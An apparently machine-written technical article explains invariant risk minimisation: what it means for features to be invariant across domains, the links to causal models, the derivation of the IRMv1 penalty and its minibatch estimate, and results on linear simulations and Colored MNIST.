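# Invariant risk minimisation and domain-invariant encoders: when a shared optimal decoder identifies causal features

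## What it means for an encoder to be invariant across domains

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains a predictor on data from several sources so that it still works on data from a new one. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. They suggested that features supporting the same best prediction rule in every source probably reflect what causes the target, while correlations that vary between sources drop out. Lopez-Paz (2026), one of IRM's four original authors, still defends the principle in *Against All Likelihood*, but concedes that experiments gave only limited evidence that IRM beats ordinary training. When the principle works depends first on what "invariant" means.

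### Cows, camels and wildlife cameras

The standard example is a classifier trained on photographs in which most cows stand on green pasture and most camels in desert. A network that minimises training error can label nearly all of these photographs correctly by using green to predict cows and beige to predict camels, but it then misclassifies a cow on a beach.

The story is a thought experiment, but real photographs support it. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, gave pictures of cows to a commercial image-labelling service. For a cow on an alpine pasture, it returned "cow" with confidence 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore but no animal. This test used only three pictures, so the main experiment is better evidence. The researchers trained a classifier on images from motion-triggered wildlife cameras at ten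 places in the American Southwest. It misclassified 19% of the animals in images taken at the same places on other days, and 41% at nine new places. The overall mix of species was similar, so a change in how common each animal is probably does not explain the gap. Cropping every image to the animal reduced the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate at the new places was still more than twice the rate at the old ones, so the visible background is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

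Arjovsky and colleagues observe that training data usually come from several places, and that people lose track of which examples came from where when they shuffle the data together. Suppose 80% of the cows stand on grass in pictures from one country and 90% in pictures from another. The link between cows and grass is strong in both, but the difference in its strength suggests that it may not hold elsewhere.

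### One decoder for every domain

A domain $e$ is one data source or condition, with its own joint distribution of inputs $X^e$ and targets $Y^e$ (many papers say "environment"). An encoder $\Phi$ maps the input to features, and a decoder $w$ maps the features to a prediction. The risk of a predictor $f$ in domain $e$ is its expected loss there, $R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)]$. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss on the pooled data. The quantity of real interest is the out-of-distribution risk,

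$$R^{\mathrm{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}} R^e(f),$$

the worst risk over all domains that could occur, including ones that nobody has observed. Nobody can compute it from the training domains, so IRM puts a testable property in its place. An encoder $\Phi$ is domain-invariant across a set of domains if a single decoder minimises the risk in all of them at once:

$$w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{for every } e.$$

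IRM then picks one of the encoders with this property that has the lowest total training risk. The definition itself does not limit the risk, so a decoder can be the best available in every domain and still predict poorly, and its risk can differ between domains.

For the usual losses the definition has a more concrete form. Let the decoder be any function at all. It can then choose its output separately for each feature value $h$, and the minimisation splits into one small problem per value. With squared loss, the expected loss of answering $c$ at $h$ is

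$$\mathbb{E}[(c - Y^e)^2 \mid \Phi(X^e) = h] = \big(c - \mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h).$$

Only the first term depends on $c$, so the best answer is the conditional mean. With cross-entropy loss and a label of 0 or 1, the best output is the log-odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of label 1 given $h$. That probability is again the conditional mean of $Y$, and each value of $p$ has its own log-odds. Either way, two domains can share an optimal decoder exactly when

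$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'}) = h]$$

for every $h$ that occurs in both. The converse is easy: where the means agree, let $w(h)$ be their common value (or its log-odds), and $w$ is optimal everywhere. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, write out the proof. They also deal with an awkward case in which the features settle the label completely. The ideal log-odds are then infinite, and the definition has to accept decoders that come arbitrarily close to the optimum.

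Suppose that half of the animals in each country are cows, and that camels stand on grass in 20% of their pictures in the first country and 10% in the second. An animal on a green background is then a cow with probability 0.8 in the first country and 0.9 in the second, so an encoder that encodes only the background has no decoder that is optimal in both. An encoder that encodes the animal's shape does have one, provided that an animal with a given shape is equally likely to be a cow in each country.

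The strength of the condition depends on the loss and the decoder. For classification with cross-entropy, the mean of the label determines its whole distribution, so the condition requires the target to be independent of the domain given the features, as Lopez-Paz notes. For a numerical target with squared loss, only the mean given the features has to match across domains, and the spread may vary. In *CRIC*, Tang and Liu (2024) call equality of the mean the minimal requirement among the invariance assumptions in use. Restricting the decoder weakens the condition further. If the encoder only selects some of the input variables and the decoder is linear, the condition reduces to equal regression coefficients across domains, as *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) points out.

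*What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) stresses that invariance has meaning only where the domains overlap, which is why the definition includes the words "that occurs in both". If every photograph carried a watermark naming its country, an encoder that kept the watermark would never produce the same features for two countries, and it would count as invariant only because there was nothing to compare.

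A constant encoder can also satisfy the invariance condition, and only the search for low risk rules it out. If $\Phi(X) = 0$ for every input, the condition reduces to $\mathbb{E}[Y^e] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'}]$. This holds if half the pictures in each country show cows, and the shared optimal decoder then assigns "cow" a probability of one half for every picture. Tang and Liu, who study a score for how invariant an encoder is, note that a constant encoder can score perfectly and still be of little use for prediction.

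### Three demands under one name

Much of the literature uses "domain-invariant" differently. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, sort methods by what they require to be equal across domains and find that these requirements often contradict one another. Three of these requirements matter most here.

| Demand | What is equal in all domains | For cows and camels |
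|---|---|---|
| Equal feature distributions | $P(\Phi(X^e))$ | Each feature value turns up equally often in both countries |
| Equal feature distributions given the label | $P(\Phi(X^e) \mid Y^e)$ | Cows have the same mix of features in both countries, and so do camels |
| Equal best prediction given the features | $\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h]$ | A given feature value means "cow" equally often in both countries |

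Domain-adversarial training aims to make the distribution of features the same in every domain. A second network learns to predict the domain from the features, while the encoder learns to make that prediction fail and still predict the label. Beery and colleagues tried a version of this on their wildlife images and saw no improvement. In unsupervised domain adaptation, the new domain supplies inputs without labels. The survey of methods in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Kim, Jo and colleagues, 2026) shows that "domain-invariant features" in this field still usually means matched distributions, either overall or within each class. IRM instead aims for features for which the same predictor is optimal across domains.

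Equal feature distributions and equal best prediction are different demands, and a small example shows that neither implies the other. Let $X$ record whether a person has had contact with a toxin and $Y$ whether that person falls ill. In both towns, 90% of exposed people and 10% of unexposed people fall ill, but half of the population is exposed in town A and 90% in town B. The encoder that reports exposure, $\Phi(X) = X$, gives the same best prediction in both towns, so it is the one to keep. But its distribution differs between the towns, so it violates the demand for equal feature distributions. With a yes-or-no input, only a constant encoder meets that demand, and it discards the cause of illness because exposure is more common in B. The constant encoder fails the demand for equal best prediction, since 50% of people are ill in A and 82% in B. The exposure encoder also fails if feature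 distributions only have to match within each label, since 90% of the ill in A were exposed and about 99% of the ill in B.

The example is a two-valued case of a model from Arjovsky and colleagues, in which only the distribution of the input changes and the label is a noisy function of it. They show that, for almost all pairs of input distributions, no informative encoder has features that match within each label. They also warn that matching features can limit accuracy when class frequencies differ between domains. Suppose that half of the examples are positive in the training domain and 90% in the new one. A classifier on matched features has to predict "positive" equally often in both, and if it does so half the time, its accuracy in the new domain cannot exceed 60%. (The paper prints 20%, which looks like a slip.) Training without regard to the new domain could give higher accuracy. *Robust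 Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) makes the more general point that pushing features towards independence from the domain may discard information that helps to predict the target.

### Structural equations and interventions

The link between invariance and causes comes from structural equation models. Such a model writes each variable as a function of some of the others and of its own random noise,

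$$X_i \leftarrow f_i(\mathrm{Pa}(X_i), N_i),$$

and the variables in $\mathrm{Pa}(X_i)$, its parents, are its direct causes. The arrow stands for how the world sets the value of $X_i$, so one cannot rearrange the equation to make $X_i$ a cause of its parents. An intervention replaces one or more of the equations and leaves the others alone. Perhaps town B lies downwind of a factory: its equation for exposure differs from the one in A, while the equation for illness is the same. An intervention of this kind changes which values of the causes reach the target's equation, and how often, but leaves untouched what the equation does with them. This is why 90% of the exposed fall ill in either town.

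That last step assumes that no domain changes the target's own function or the distribution of its noise. Patel calls this assumption modularity. The noise terms must also be mutually independent. If poverty raised both exposure and susceptibility, and the model omitted it, exposure would carry information about susceptibility, and the amount could differ between towns. Arjovsky and colleagues relax modularity slightly by letting the variance of the target's noise change within a finite range, because this leaves the conditional mean unchanged.

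### Invariant features need not be causes

Under modularity, the full set of direct causes is always invariant, and so are some other sets. Patel proves that any set of variables is invariant if it contains all the direct causes and no descendants of the target, meaning variables that the target influences directly or through other variables. For example, once exposure is known, distance from the factory adds no information about illness, so exposure and distance together are as invariant as exposure alone. In Patel's simulations on eight randomly generated models, a statistical test accepted such enlarged sets between 92% and 100% of the time. The extra variable does not harm the ideal prediction, since the best decoder ignores it, and it misleads only readers who treat the features as a list of causes.

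The direct causes are the smallest invariant set only if the domains differ in the right ways. Each cause must shift enough across domains that omitting it would detectably break invariance, and the path from the target to each of its descendants must change enough that including any descendant would also do so. Lopez-Paz cites the philosopher James Woodward, who holds that a generalisation is causal if and only if it is invariant under some appropriate set of interventions. Training domains are not guaranteed to include those interventions.

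Effects of the target can also satisfy the IRM condition, which requires a single decoder to be optimal in every domain. Wang and Veitch discuss a model that screens photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages blood vessels in the eye. Researchers found that its performance varied across 11 clinics in Thailand, for reasons such as room lighting and worn cameras. The encoder should keep vessel damage, which is an effect of the disease. Suppose that damage is visible in 90% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it, at every clinic. If half of the patients at every clinic have the disease, a patient with visible damage has it with probability 0.9 everywhere, so this effect satisfies the IRM condition. If only 10% of patients at one clinic have the disease, the probability there is 0.5, and no single decoder is optimal at every clinic. Wang and Veitch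 conclude that when the target causes the input, as it does here, the better requirement is that the features have the same distribution in every domain given the label. They find that requiring a shared optimal decoder suits inputs that mix causes and effects of the target.

It is debatable whether the cow photographs belong with the retinas. One argument is that an animal causes its picture, so the label causes the input. A character in the dialogue that closes *Invariant Risk Minimization* replies that the label is a human annotation, made by looking at the picture, so the pixels cause the label. On that view, predicting a tumour biopsy from an X-ray image is a different kind of problem from naming the animal in a photograph.

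### Five conditions for success

Even among encoders that are invariant in every possible domain, training can choose the wrong one. Kamath and colleagues construct a family of domains, each with its own value of $\theta$ between $-1/6$ and $1/3$, and two features that are invariant across all of them. Predicting from the first has risk 0.47 in every domain, while predicting from the second has risk $0.47 + 0.09\,\theta$. If $\theta$ is negative in all the training domains, IRM chooses the second feature, although its risk rises towards 0.50, the risk of always predicting zero, as $\theta$ approaches $1/3$.

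An encoder is feasible if it satisfies the shared-decoder condition in the training domains, whatever its risk. For IRM to succeed, five things have to hold:

1. The wanted encoder is feasible.
2. No misleading encoder, one that relies on unstable features, is feasible.
3. Training risk is lower for the wanted encoder than for any other feasible one, including the constant.
4. An actual algorithm finds it from finite data, where conditional averages hardly ever match exactly.
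5. It predicts well in the domains where people use it.

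## Three variables in a linear model: from the two-level problem to a trainable penalty

Arjovsky and colleagues introduce IRM with a regression small enough to solve by hand. It has two inputs, one a cause of the target and the other an effect:

$$X_1 \leftarrow N(0, s), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + N(0, s), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + N(0, 1).$$

Here $N(0,s)$ stands for fresh Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance $s$. The two training domains have $s = 10$ and $s = 20$, and the task is to predict $Y$ from $X_1$ and $X_2$. In both domains $X_2$ is a copy of $Y$ with a little noise added, so it predicts $Y$ far better than $X_1$ does. But $X_2$ does not influence $Y$. Intervening on $X_2$ breaks its link to $Y$, and a predictor that relies on $X_2$ then fails.

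### Three regressions and one stable coefficient

All the variables have mean zero, so we can compute the least-squares coefficients from five average products. Three of them, $\mathbb{E}[X_1^2]$, $\mathbb{E}[X_1 Y]$ and $\mathbb{E}[X_1 X_2]$, equal $s$. The other two are $\mathbb{E}[X_2 Y] = 2s$ and $\mathbb{E}[X_2^2] = 2s+1$. They give the following coefficients.

| Inputs used | Coefficients | At $s=10$ | At $s=20$ |
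|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | $1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ | $2s/(2s+1)$ | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | $1/(s+1)$ and $s/(s+1)$ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Only the regression on $X_1$ keeps its coefficient. The others change with $s$, though not by much.

ERM on equal amounts of data from both domains sees the average of the two sets of products, which is what a single domain with $s = 15$ would produce. Its answer is therefore $(1/16,\ 15/16)$, almost all of it on the effect. A general predictor $aX_1 + bX_2$ has risk

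$$R_s(a,b) = s\big[(1-a-b)^2 + (1-b)^2\big] + b^2.$$

The ERM predictor has risk 0.92 in one training domain and 0.96 in the other, whereas the causal predictor $(1,0)$ has risk 10 and 20, so training risk alone gives no reason to prefer the causal predictor.

The causal predictor has an advantage only in other domains, so the case for it depends on which domains could occur. If an intervention sets $X_2$ to one million, the ERM predictor is wrong by more than 900,000, while the causal predictor's risk is still $s$. An intervention could set $X_2$ arbitrarily high, so every predictor with $b \neq 0$ has infinite out-of-distribution risk. A smaller change, to $s = 0.1$, also reverses the ranking, giving the ERM predictor a risk of 0.88 and the causal predictor a risk of 0.1. But if the equation for $X_2$ never changes and $s$ stays above 0.9, the ERM predictor is better.

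### Why other notions of robustness miss the cause

Minimising the worst training risk instead of the average does not help, because $R_s(a,b)$ never decreases as $s$ grows. The worst domain is therefore always $s = 20$, and the method fits that domain alone. The solution, $(1/21,\ 20/21)$, puts even more weight on $X_2$ than ERM does. Some versions first subtract a baseline from each domain's risk, such as the variance of $Y$ in that domain, so that a noisy domain does not dominate. With that baseline, the method fits $s = 10$ alone and returns $(1/11,\ 10/11)$.

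A general result proved by Arjovsky and colleagues explains why. Under standard regularity conditions, any minimiser of the worst training risk is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks, with non-negative weights. In this example, every such average acts like one domain with $s$ between 10 and 20, so the weight on $X_2$ never falls below 0.909. The method interpolates between the training domains and does not use the fact that the coefficient on $X_2$ changes between them.

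Requiring equal risk in every domain goes wrong in a different way. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) proposes penalising the variance of the training risks, and its own algebra shows where this fails. The risk above is independent of $s$ only if $b = 1$ and $a = 0$, which gives a predictor that uses only the effect and has risk 1 in both domains. The correct causal predictor has unequal risks because the target's own noise differs between the domains. When only the noise in $X_2$ varies, equal risks do identify the cause.

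Invariant causal prediction (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2016), the main inspiration for IRM, looks for a subset of the inputs whose regression errors have the same distribution in every domain. In this example the errors of the regression on $X_1$ have variance $s$, so the method rejects the true cause. IRM requires only that the best prediction given the features be the same in every domain, and the regression on $X_1$ meets that requirement.

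### The two-level problem

Written out in full, IRM minimises the total training risk, $\sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi)$, over all pairs of an encoder $\Phi$ and a decoder $w$ for which

$$R^e(w \circ \Phi) \le R^e(w' \circ \Phi) \quad \text{for every decoder } w' \text{ and every training domain } e.$$

The outer level searches for an encoder and a decoder with low total risk. The problem is hard because the inequality forms an inner level, with a further minimisation for each domain. Checking whether a single encoder is feasible requires finding the best decoders in every domain, which for a large model means several training runs. A small change to the encoder changes all of those decoders, and a gradient method would have to track how. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) describes the problem as highly non-convex, so even a method that handles the inner level can stop at a poor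 solution.

One can replace each inner minimisation with the condition that its gradient is zero. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) does this and applies a standard splitting algorithm to the resulting constrained problem. Arjovsky and colleagues instead turn the constraint into a penalty, so that ordinary gradient training applies. Their version, IRMv1, is among the best-known approximations of IRM, and *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) lists several later methods that build on its penalty.

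### Building the penalty

The penalised objective has the form

$$\sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda\, \mathbb{D}(w, \Phi, e),$$

where $\mathbb{D}$ measures how far the decoder $w$ is from being optimal in domain $e$, and $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how much that matters relative to the risk. Everything depends on the choice of $\mathbb{D}$.

**Distance between decoders.** With squared loss and a linear decoder, each domain usually has a single best decoder $w^e_\Phi$, which least squares gives directly. The obvious measure is the squared distance $\|w - w^e_\Phi\|^2$. To test it, take the encoder $\Phi(x) = (x_1,\ c\,x_2)$ and the decoder $w = (1, 0)$. At $c = 0$ the encoder drops $X_2$, and this decoder is optimal in both domains. At any other $c$ the encoder passes $X_2$ on, the best decoder is $\big(\tfrac{1}{s+1},\ \tfrac{s}{c(s+1)}\big)$, and the squared distance is

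$$\Big(\frac{s}{s+1}\Big)^2 \Big(1 + \frac{1}{c^2}\Big).$$

When $c$ is tiny, the best decoder compensates with a huge coefficient. The penalty therefore grows without limit as the encoder approaches the right answer, $c = 0$, and drops to zero only at that exact point. A gradient method would move away from it, since the penalty falls as $|c|$ grows. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) says that the penalty falls to zero for large $|c|$, but the formula gives a limit of $(s/(s+1))^2$, or 0.83 at $s = 10$. This does not change the direction of the gradient. The paper also reports that even heavy regularisation of the inner regression did not fix the problem.

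**Violation of the normal equations.** The blow-up comes from a matrix inversion. The best linear decoder solves the normal equations $\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\, w = \mathbb{E}[\Phi Y]$, and computing it means inverting the matrix on the left, which becomes singular as $c$ approaches zero. One can skip the inversion and measure how badly $w$ violates the equations:

$$\mathbb{D}_{\text{lin}}(w,\Phi,e) = \big\|\, \mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top]\, w - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e)\, Y^e] \,\big\|^2.$$

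For the same encoder and decoder, this equals $c^2 s^2$, which is $100c^2$ in one domain and $400c^2$ in the other. Both functions are smooth and have their only minimum at $c = 0$. In general, $\mathbb{D}_{\text{lin}}$ is zero exactly when $w$ is an optimal linear decoder for that domain.

**A fixed decoder.** Rescaling can shrink the new measure without changing the predictor. If the encoder's output is multiplied by 0.01 and the decoder by 100, the predictions and the risk stay the same, but $\mathbb{D}_{\text{lin}}$ shrinks by a factor of 10,000. Training could repeat this to drive the penalty towards zero for any predictor, including the one that ERM returns. Fixing the decoder prevents this without ruling out any predictors, because the decoder can undo any invertible change to the encoder's output, and such a change can be chosen to give the decoder any non-zero value. Training then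 searches for encoders that make the chosen decoder optimal in every domain.

**A single number.** It may seem odd that the fixed decoder could be $(1, 0, \ldots, 0)$, which ignores every feature but the first. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that for linear predictors one feature is in fact enough. Write the predictor as $f(x) = v \cdot x$ and suppose that each domain's risk is convex and differentiable in $v$. Then $v$ splits into a linear encoder and a linear decoder that is optimal in every domain if and only if

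$$v \cdot \nabla R^e(v) = 0 \quad \text{for every } e.$$

With the encoder fixed, changing the decoder moves $v$ within a subspace that contains $v$. If the decoder is optimal, the risk has zero slope in every direction within that subspace, including along $v$. For the converse, we can choose an encoder that outputs the single number $v \cdot x$. The slope of the risk with respect to a scalar decoder, evaluated at 1, is then $v \cdot \nabla R^e(v)$. If this slope is zero in every domain, 1 is the optimal decoder in every domain because the risk is convex.

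The last step extends the penalty beyond squared loss. Up to a constant factor, the violation of the normal equations is the gradient of the risk with respect to the decoder, and this gradient exists for other differentiable losses too. The result is IRMv1:

$$\min_\Phi \sum_e R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\, \big\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2.$$

The encoder $\Phi$ now outputs the prediction itself, and $w$ is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1. The penalty in a domain is zero if scaling all predictions slightly up or down by a common factor would not reduce the risk there to first order. For squared loss, the gradient with respect to $w$ is $2\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(\Phi - Y)]$, so the penalty is zero when the average product of the prediction and its error is zero. With $\lambda = 0$, the method is ERM.

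The derivation justifies the scalar multiplier for linear predictors. With a nonlinear encoder, the multiplier tests a weaker condition than the full constraint, and Kamath and colleagues found problems in which the wrong encoder satisfies this weaker condition. We cannot simply use a nonlinear decoder instead. Arjovsky (2021) points out in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* that the risk is then generally not convex in the decoder, and a zero gradient may mark a saddle point instead of a minimum.

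### Estimating the penalty from small batches

Neural networks train on small random batches of data, and squaring the gradient from one batch overestimates the true squared gradient on average. If $\hat g$ is the gradient on a batch and $g$ is its true value, then $\mathbb{E}[\hat g^2] = g^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat g)$.

The excess would bias training towards useless predictors. In the three-variable example, the causal predictor's true gradient is zero, but the gradient estimated from $n$ samples has variance $4s^2/n$. With $s = 20$ and $n = 100$, sampling noise alone would give the causal predictor an average penalty of 16, while the null predictor, which always outputs zero, would have no penalty.

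Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this by drawing two independent batches from the same domain and multiplying their gradients. Since the batches are independent, $\mathbb{E}[\hat g_1 \hat g_2] = g^2$, so the product is correct on average, although it can be negative on a given step. Their sample code shuffles each domain's data, then computes one gradient from the even-numbered examples and the other from the odd-numbered ones.

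### The constraint in the three-variable example

For the predictor $aX_1 + bX_2$, the zero-gradient condition becomes

$$s\big[(a+b)(a+b-1) + b(b-1)\big] + b^2 = 0.$$

With one domain, the solutions form an ellipse in the $(a,b)$ plane, which contains the best-scaled predictor for each ratio of $a$ to $b$. The ellipse passes through $(0,0)$ and all three regressions in the table above for that value of $s$. A single domain therefore cannot separate the cause from the effect, since even the ordinary least-squares fit satisfies the constraint.

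Adding a second domain leaves only two predictors. Subtracting the equation for $s = 10$ from the one for $s = 20$ shows that the square bracket must be zero, and either equation then gives $b^2 = 0$. With $b = 0$ the bracket reduces to $a(a-1)$, so the only solutions are the null predictor $(0,0)$ and the causal predictor $(1,0)$. The null predictor has total training risk $20 + 40 = 60$ and the causal predictor has $10 + 20 = 30$, so IRM selects the causal predictor, even though its total training risk is about 16 times that of ERM.

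This is the solution of the exact problem. IRMv1 with a finite $\lambda$ only approaches it, and does so slowly in this example. The condition $b^2 = 0$ has a double root, so the two ellipses touch at $(1,0)$ without crossing. Near that point they almost coincide, and a predictor can therefore put some weight on $X_2$ while nearly satisfying both conditions. Along the best such path, the penalty grows only as $b^4$, while the training risk falls in proportion to $b$.

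With $\lambda = 1{,}000$ the minimum of the IRMv1 objective is near $(0.92,\ 0.23)$, and with $\lambda = 100{,}000$ it is near $(0.99,\ 0.055)$. Cutting the weight on $X_2$ tenfold takes roughly a thousandfold increase in $\lambda$. The sample code in the 2019 paper, which trains on a closely related problem, multiplies the risk by 0.00001 and leaves the penalty at full weight, which is equivalent to $\lambda = 100{,}000$. Even with this $\lambda$, the remaining weight on $X_2$ would make predictions badly wrong if an intervention set $X_2$ to one million, though it would do little harm under modest changes.

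A large $\lambda$ gives the objective another local minimum close to the null predictor, and gradient descent that starts nearby can stay there. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that the penalised problem is non-convex in general and sensitive to where training starts.

### The same graph with a different change between domains

Two domains suffice here partly because of how they differ. Arjovsky uses another version of the example, in which both noise variances stay at 1 and the link to the effect varies instead: $X_2 \leftarrow \beta Y + N(0,1)$, with $\beta = 10$ in one training domain and $\beta = 20$ in the other. The effect is now even less reliable, because $\beta$ could become negative in a new domain. ERM returns about $(0.18,\ 0.05)$. At $\beta = -200$, its predictor's risk is about 277, compared with 1 for the causal predictor.

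Arjovsky writes that IRM, trained on these two domains, yields predictors that work for every $\beta$. The constraint does not guarantee this. Besides $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$, the two equations have a third solution,

$$a = -\tfrac{133}{167} \approx -0.80, \qquad b = \tfrac{10}{167} \approx 0.06.$$

This predictor has zero penalty in both domains. No decoder, scalar or otherwise, could improve on it in either domain, because all the variables are Gaussian and the mean of $Y$ given the prediction equals the prediction. Its risks are 1.60 and 0.40, which add up to exactly 2, as do the causal predictor's risks of 1 and 1. The ideal two-level problem therefore ends in a tie between the causal predictor and one whose risk at $\beta = -200$ is above 350. A third training domain with any other value of $\beta$ would break the tie, because the misleading predictor fails there. Accordingly, the general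 guarantee for linear models needs more domains as the number of inputs grows.

### The claim about direct causes

The example suggests that invariance leads to causes, and Arjovsky and colleagues state a general version. It concerns the set of all domains that valid interventions can produce. An intervention on the structural equations is valid if

- the graph of causes still has no cycles,
- the mean of $Y$ given its direct causes stays the same, and
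- the variance of $Y$ given its direct causes stays within a finite range.

The claim is that three conditions on a predictor are equivalent across all the resulting domains: it is invariant, it has the lowest possible out-of-distribution risk, and it uses only the direct causes of $Y$ and predicts the mean of $Y$ given them.

The 2019 paper gives no proof. Arjovsky proves a version in which the graph stays fixed and interventions may replace any equation except the target's. The proof uses, for each input value $x$, the domain in which an intervention holds every input at $x$. Because the input is constant there, the best prediction is the mean of $Y$ in that domain, which depends only on the values of the direct causes. A decoder that is optimal in every domain must predict this mean correctly for every $x$, so it must be the causal predictor.

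The proof uses a separate experiment for every possible input, with all the variables controlled. Arjovsky states that with fewer interventions the causal predictor may be one of many invariant predictors, as in the $\beta$ example.

The link to out-of-distribution risk is weaker than the claim implies. Arjovsky's proof shows that the causal predictor has the lowest worst-case risk. For the converse, that a predictor with the lowest worst-case risk is invariant, the theorem includes the shared optimal decoder in its condition. Without that requirement, the converse can fail. If the target is much noisier for some values of its causes than for others, a predictor can be slightly wrong where the noise is small and still have the lowest worst-case risk.

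The null predictor is a further exception when the decoder is linear. Take the original example again and hold the inputs at $(x_1, x_2)$. The zero-gradient condition becomes

$$(a x_1 + b x_2)(a x_1 + b x_2 - x_1) = 0.$$

For this to hold at every $(x_1, x_2)$, the predictor must be either $(1,0)$ or $(0,0)$. The null predictor therefore satisfies the constraint under every intervention, and the linear form of the theorem has to exclude it. Letting the decoder output any constant would rule out the null predictor, because $Y$ has mean 5 when $X_1$ is held at 5 and −5 when $X_1$ is held at −5, so no single constant is right for both.

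With a linear decoder, minimising risk rules out the null predictor only if a better predictor satisfies the invariance constraint. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example in which none does. Let $Y = X^2$, where $X$ is Gaussian with mean zero and a variance that differs between domains. Although $X$ is the only cause of $Y$ and determines it completely, the only linear predictor that satisfies the constraint is $0 \cdot X$. Enforcing invariance can therefore leave no useful predictor when the model is too simple to express the causal relationship. They suggest using validation data to reduce the penalty in such cases, which moves the method back towards ERM.

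Invariance across all possible domains would also limit the error directly. Suppose that the loss never exceeds $C$, that the expected training loss is at most $\delta_1$ at every feature value, and that the distribution of the target given the features differs between any two possible domains by at most $\delta_2$ in total variation (the largest gap in the probability of any event). Arjovsky shows that the risk in a new domain is then at most $\delta_1 + C\delta_2$. We can establish $\delta_1$ from the training data, but $\delta_2$ also depends on unseen domains, so the bound relies on the assumption that invariance in the training domains extends to all the others.

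### Simulations with twenty inputs

To see whether IRMv1 recovers causes from finite samples, Arjovsky and colleagues enlarged the example. They gave $X_1$ and $X_2$ ten dimensions each, drew the coefficients at random and varied three features of the problem, which made eight settings:

- A hidden ten-dimensional variable influenced $X_1$, $Y$ and $X_2$, or had no influence.
- The learner saw the inputs directly, or saw only a scrambled version in which an orthogonal matrix had mixed causes with effects.
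- The noise that changed between domains was either the target's or that of $X_2$.

They drew 1,000 samples from three training domains with noise scales of 0.2, 2 and 5, and chose $\lambda$ by the results in the last domain. After undoing any scrambling, they compared the learned weights with the true ones. A perfect result has the correct weights on the causes and zero weight on the effects.

IRMv1 gave the most accurate weights of the three methods overall, and in most cases its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than those of ERM. Invariant causal prediction was too conservative. It rejected most of the inputs as causes, so it put little weight on the effects but made large errors on the causes. In the scrambled settings, it also could not separate causes from effects, because it selects subsets of inputs and every input was a mixture of both.

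*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports a rerun of the experiment with seven trials per setting. When the noise in $X_2$ varied, the mean squared error of IRM's weights was at most 0.006, even with the hidden variable present. That is a good result, since a hidden common cause violates the assumption of independent noise. The settings in which the target's noise varied, as it does in the three-variable example, were harder. With no hidden variable and no scrambling, IRM's error was 0.005 on the causes and 0.10 on the effects. The method that equalises risks had an error of 19 on the effects in the same setting, in line with its failure on paper. (The formulas in the 2019 paper appear to swap the labels of the two noise settings: they hold the target's noise constant in the case that the text calls heteroskedastic, meaning that the noise level varies.)

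These experiments support IRMv1 where its derivation applies. Both the true relationship and the model are linear, and the noise scales differ by a factor of 25 between the extreme domains, which makes the unstable coefficients easy to detect.

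## Colored MNIST: the first test on images and how training decides the result

Arjovsky and colleagues' linear simulations had few enough weights that they could compare each one with its true value. Their second experiment used images, where a network has to learn the features from pixels. They coloured the handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard greyscale dataset, so that colour predicts the label better than shape does in training but is misleading in the test. The resulting dataset, Colored MNIST, became one of the most common benchmarks for IRM.

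### A colour that predicts better than the shape

The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from the digits 5–9. Each image receives its label and colour in three steps:

1. The preliminary label is 0 for the digits 0–4 and 1 for the digits 5–9.
2. The final label flips the preliminary one with probability 0.25.
3. The image turns red if the final label is 1 and green if it is 0, except that the colour flips with probability $p$.

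In the two training domains $p$ is 0.2 and 0.1, and in the test domain it is 0.9. Colour alone therefore predicts the label with 80% and 90% accuracy in training, but only 10% in the test. Shape alone gives at most 75% in every domain. On the pooled training data, a rule that uses both can do no better than follow the colour, because the odds of 85 to 15 for colour outweigh the odds of 75 to 25 for shape when the two disagree.

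Arjovsky and colleagues trained small fully connected networks and averaged the accuracy over ten runs.

| Predictor | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM (as IRMv1) | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant predictor | 75% | 75% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |

ERM's training accuracy is above 85%, the most that any rule could reach on fresh images from these domains, so the network must have memorised some of its training images. IRM's training accuracy was about 17 points lower than ERM's, and its test accuracy was about six points below that of a network trained on images without colour.

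No predictor can exceed 75% accuracy for every $p$. At $p = 0.5$ the colour carries no information, so a predictor can use only the shape, and a quarter of the labels contradict the shape at random. In the test domain alone, a predictor that followed the colour in reverse would score 90%.

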